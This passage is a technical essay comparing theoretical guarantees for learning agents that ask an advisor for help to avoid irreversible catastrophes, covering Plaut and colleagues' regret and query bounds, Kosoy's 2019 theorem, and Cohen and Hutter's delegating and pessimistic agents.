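In one dimension the exponent is 3/4, the same as in Kosoy's regret bound, but here it applies to the number of queries too. The exponent increases quickly with the number of dimensions, because the agent needs advice throughout the space. In ten dimensions, ignoring constants, the query rate falls to 1% only at a horizon of $10^{44}$ steps.

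The settings aren't the best possible ones. The three parts of the proof give a regret of order $n^2r/K$ and a number of queries of order $K+r^{-d}$. Choosing $K=n^{2d/(2d+1)}$ and $r=n^{-2/(2d+1)}$ instead lowers both exponents to $2d/(2d+1)$:

| Dimensions | Published exponent | $n = 10^8$ | Retuned exponent | $n = 10^8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 1 million | 2/3 | 215,000 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 4.6 million | 4/5 | 2.5 million |
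| 5 | 11/12 | 22 million | 10/11 | 19 million |
| 10 | 21/22 | 43 million | 20/21 | 42 million |

In the worked example, this reduces the regret bound from 5 million to about 1.1 million and the number of queries from about 1.02 million to 650,000. Plaut and colleagues say they chose simpler, slightly looser bounds for readability, which may explain the choice.

In one dimension, the algorithm in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* makes on the order of $n^{5/6}$ queries, up to logarithmic factors. Its damage bound, combined with the last part of the new proof, gives a regret of order $n^{2/3}$. The retuned version matches that regret with fewer queries.

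Both $K$ and $r$ depend on the horizon. Plaut and colleagues write that standard doubling tricks remove the need to know it. With these, the agent restarts the algorithm with a longer horizon each time the old one runs out. This works for counting wrong predictions but doesn't seem to work for damage. The early phases are short, so the algorithm uses a large radius in them and takes a risk that doesn't shrink however long the whole run is. In the example, the guarantee for a phase of 10,000 steps allows total damage of 0.5. If the agent has a fixed chance of entering a trap early on, its regret grows linearly with the length of the run.

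### Why the advisor's policy must be simple

The main negative result in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* is that local generalization alone is not enough. Without a condition on the policy class, any algorithm must either query at a linear rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. This holds even if the advisor is perfectly safe and the inputs are independent random numbers between 0 and 1.

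The proof uses the construction with many sections described earlier, with $f$ sections of equal width and two actions. The wrong action causes a catastrophe with probability $L/(4f)$ on average and at most $L/(2f)$, which it reaches at the middle of a section. The risk is zero at the edges, so the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization.

In the earlier example, with a million steps, 1,000 queries and 10,000 sections, the agent makes about 450,000 wrong choices. If $L = 1$, the average risk per wrong choice is 0.000025, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-11.25}$, or one in 77,000.

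The number of sections has to lie between the number of queries and the number of steps. With as many sections as steps, each wrong choice would do so little harm that the agent would survive with probability at least $e^{-L/2}$, or 61% for $L = 1$. With only as many sections as queries, the agent could ask about every section. If the number of queries is sublinear in the number of steps, a suitable number of sections always exists.

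This result is about a series of separate inputs, but the construction also works in an MDP where a catastrophe moves the agent to a dead state with no reward and every other step gives a reward of 1. In the example, the agent survives for about 89,000 of the million steps on average, while the advisor never dies. The agent learns almost nothing from surviving a choice because the risks are so small.

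Simple policies without local generalization aren't enough either. If every deviation from the advisor were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* proves that this is impossible even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension. In the braking example, the agent can narrow down the advisor's distance but can't find it exactly.

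Kosoy's theorem escapes the negative result because its list of hypotheses is finite and doesn't grow with the horizon.

### Compared with the 2019 theorem

| | Kosoy's sane advisor | Plaut and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | optimal policy | advisor |
| Advisor | may act at random, but never unsafely, and must sometimes act optimally | any fixed deterministic policy that satisfies the conditions |
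| What the agent knows | rewards, and a list of $N$ hypotheses about the environment and the advisor | the class of advisor policies, and distances between states |
| States | finitely many | possibly infinitely many |
| Regret | $n^{3/4}$ | $n^{(2d+1)/(2d+2)}$ |
| Queries | $n^{1/4}$ | $n^{(2d+1)/(2d+2)}$ |

Neither theorem generalizes the other. Kosoy's agent has to learn which actions are best, so it needs hypotheses about the environment. The other agent never models the environment, so uncertainty about the environment does not increase its regret bound. This also means that a long list of candidates increases the bound much less. A class of $N$ deterministic policies with two actions has a Littlestone dimension of at most $\log_2 N$, so with $10^{10}$ policies the regret bound grows by a factor of at most 33, whereas Kosoy's worst-case bound grows as $N^{3/2}$.

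The agents make different numbers of queries because they can infer different amounts from one answer. Kosoy's agent can apply one observation to every room in a building if its hypotheses link the rooms. An agent that relies on distance learns whether an action is safe only in states near the one where it asked.

The first version of the newer work called its theorem "the first no-regret guarantee for general MDPs". It discussed Kosoy's theorem but didn't count it as a no-regret guarantee, on the grounds that the theorem analyses how regret depends on the discount, not how regret changes over time. It also mentioned a 2019 result by Maillard and colleagues, whose regret bound is linear in the worst case.

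Kosoy compares a series of agents, each built for its own discount, so the objection to Kosoy is partly right. But it is only partly right, because Plaut and colleagues also choose the parameters separately for each horizon and let the worst-case environment change with the horizon.

Kosoy's bound also implies a bound on undiscounted regret. In a finite MDP, no policy can collect more over $m$ steps than a constant plus $m$ times the best long-run average, so an agent can't build up a large lead to offset a later shortfall. Suppose the agent is behind by an average of $\Delta$ per step after $n$ steps. Its total shortfall changes by at most one unit per step, so it must also be behind for about $\Delta n$ steps before and after that point. This lowers its normalised discounted value by about $\Delta^2/e$. Since Kosoy's normalised regret is of order $n^{-1/4}$, $\Delta$ is at most of order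 $n^{-1/8}$. The agent built for horizon $n$ therefore has undiscounted regret of at most order $n^{7/8}$ against the optimal policy over its first $n$ steps, which is a poor rate but still sublinear.

So Kosoy had a no-regret guarantee for finite MDPs with traps six years earlier. The claim to be first is much stronger for MDPs with infinitely many states, which the abstract of the published version emphasises. The conclusion still claims the first such guarantee for "multichain" MDPs, meaning MDPs that may contain several groups of states the agent can't leave. That claim is too broad because it includes finite MDPs.

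No other paper from 2026 seems to bound both regret and queries when mistakes can be permanent. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) bounds the regret of an algorithm that can buy answers from an expert and learns to correct them. One term of the bound grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds and another roughly as the square root of the number of purchases, but no term accounts for lasting damage.

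### Limits instead of rates

Two papers from 2020 assume far less about the environment. It can be any member of a countable class, such as all computable environments, so its rules may change over time and no situation has to repeat. The advisor's policy also belongs to a countable class. The agent in each paper starts with a prior over these classes and updates it by Bayes' rule.

The agent of Cohen and colleagues, called Mentee, estimates how much it would learn if the advisor took the next $m$ actions, for every $m$. It delegates with a probability that rises with these estimates, and otherwise acts to maximise its expected reward. With probability 1, its chance of delegating goes to zero. The argument resembles Kosoy's count. If the chance of delegating exceeded some positive level infinitely often, the agent would gain infinite information, which is impossible because its initial uncertainty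 is finite.

Such a limit implies that the share of delegated steps goes to zero in any one environment, but it is compatible with delegating on each of the first trillion steps. Cohen and colleagues state no rate. Their main lemma does contain one, though it is extremely slow. For each $m$, it bounds the expected sum of the $(m+1)$th powers of the delegation probability that comes from runs of $m$ steps. This part therefore accounts for at most order $n^{m/(m+1)}$ delegations in $n$ steps: $n^{1/2}$ for single steps, but $n^{9/10}$ for runs of nine. Longer runs get less weight in the agent's formula, and all runs longer than $M$ steps together contribute a probability of at most $1/(M+1)$. Choosing the best cut-off $M$ gives an expected delegation rate of order

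$$\frac{\ln\ln n}{\ln n}.$$

With a factor of 3 from this calculation and other constants ignored, the rate drops below 10% only after about $10^{65}$ steps.

Mentee delegated much less than that when Cohen and colleagues tested it in a 10 × 10 grid with reward dispensers and traps. A trap gave a reward of −30 forever. The advisor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee delegated on 6.7% of steps on average and earned more than its advisor. It also beat three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps.

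The theorem guarantees that, in the limit, Mentee's expected future reward is at least what the advisor would get from the same point on. This is again regret relative to prior errors, so the theorem still holds if Mentee enters a trap. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only the exploration is safe, and that the agent may still destroy itself when it acts alone on a bad generalisation.

"Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent" uses a modest benchmark, the mentor's performance, because a more ambitious one is dangerous. The paper proves that an agent must keep trying everything if it is guaranteed, in every computable environment, to become optimal from whatever situation it is in. Unless the environment offers nearly maximal reward forever, such an agent is eventually destroyed or incapacitated, which the paper defines as losing the ability to be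 destroyed.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, dealt with the remaining danger by making the agent pessimistic. The agent takes its most probable models of the world until their combined probability reaches $\beta$, then picks the policy with the best worst case among them. It also samples one model of the world and one of the advisor according to its beliefs. The agent delegates if the advisor would do better under the sampled models than the agent would in its own worst case, by more than a random margin. It also delegates whenever its worst-case value is zero.

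This agent also matches its advisor in the limit, and its probability of delegating goes to zero. Cohen and Hutter say they would have preferred finite bounds but knew of none for performance in environments this general.

They do have a finite bound on safety. Let $E$ be any event that a program can recognise within certain limits on time and memory, such as a particular disaster. Among the agent's models is one that matches the real world until $E$ happens and pays nothing afterwards. If this model has prior probability $q$, the chance that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time by its own action is at most

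$$\frac{1-\beta}{q}.$$

If $q$ is one in a million, $\beta$ must be at least 0.99999999 to keep this chance below 1%. The designers don't have to describe $E$ or even think of it. If the advisor never causes $E$ either, $E$ probably never happens. Greater pessimism probably means more delegation early on, but a limit doesn't show how much more.
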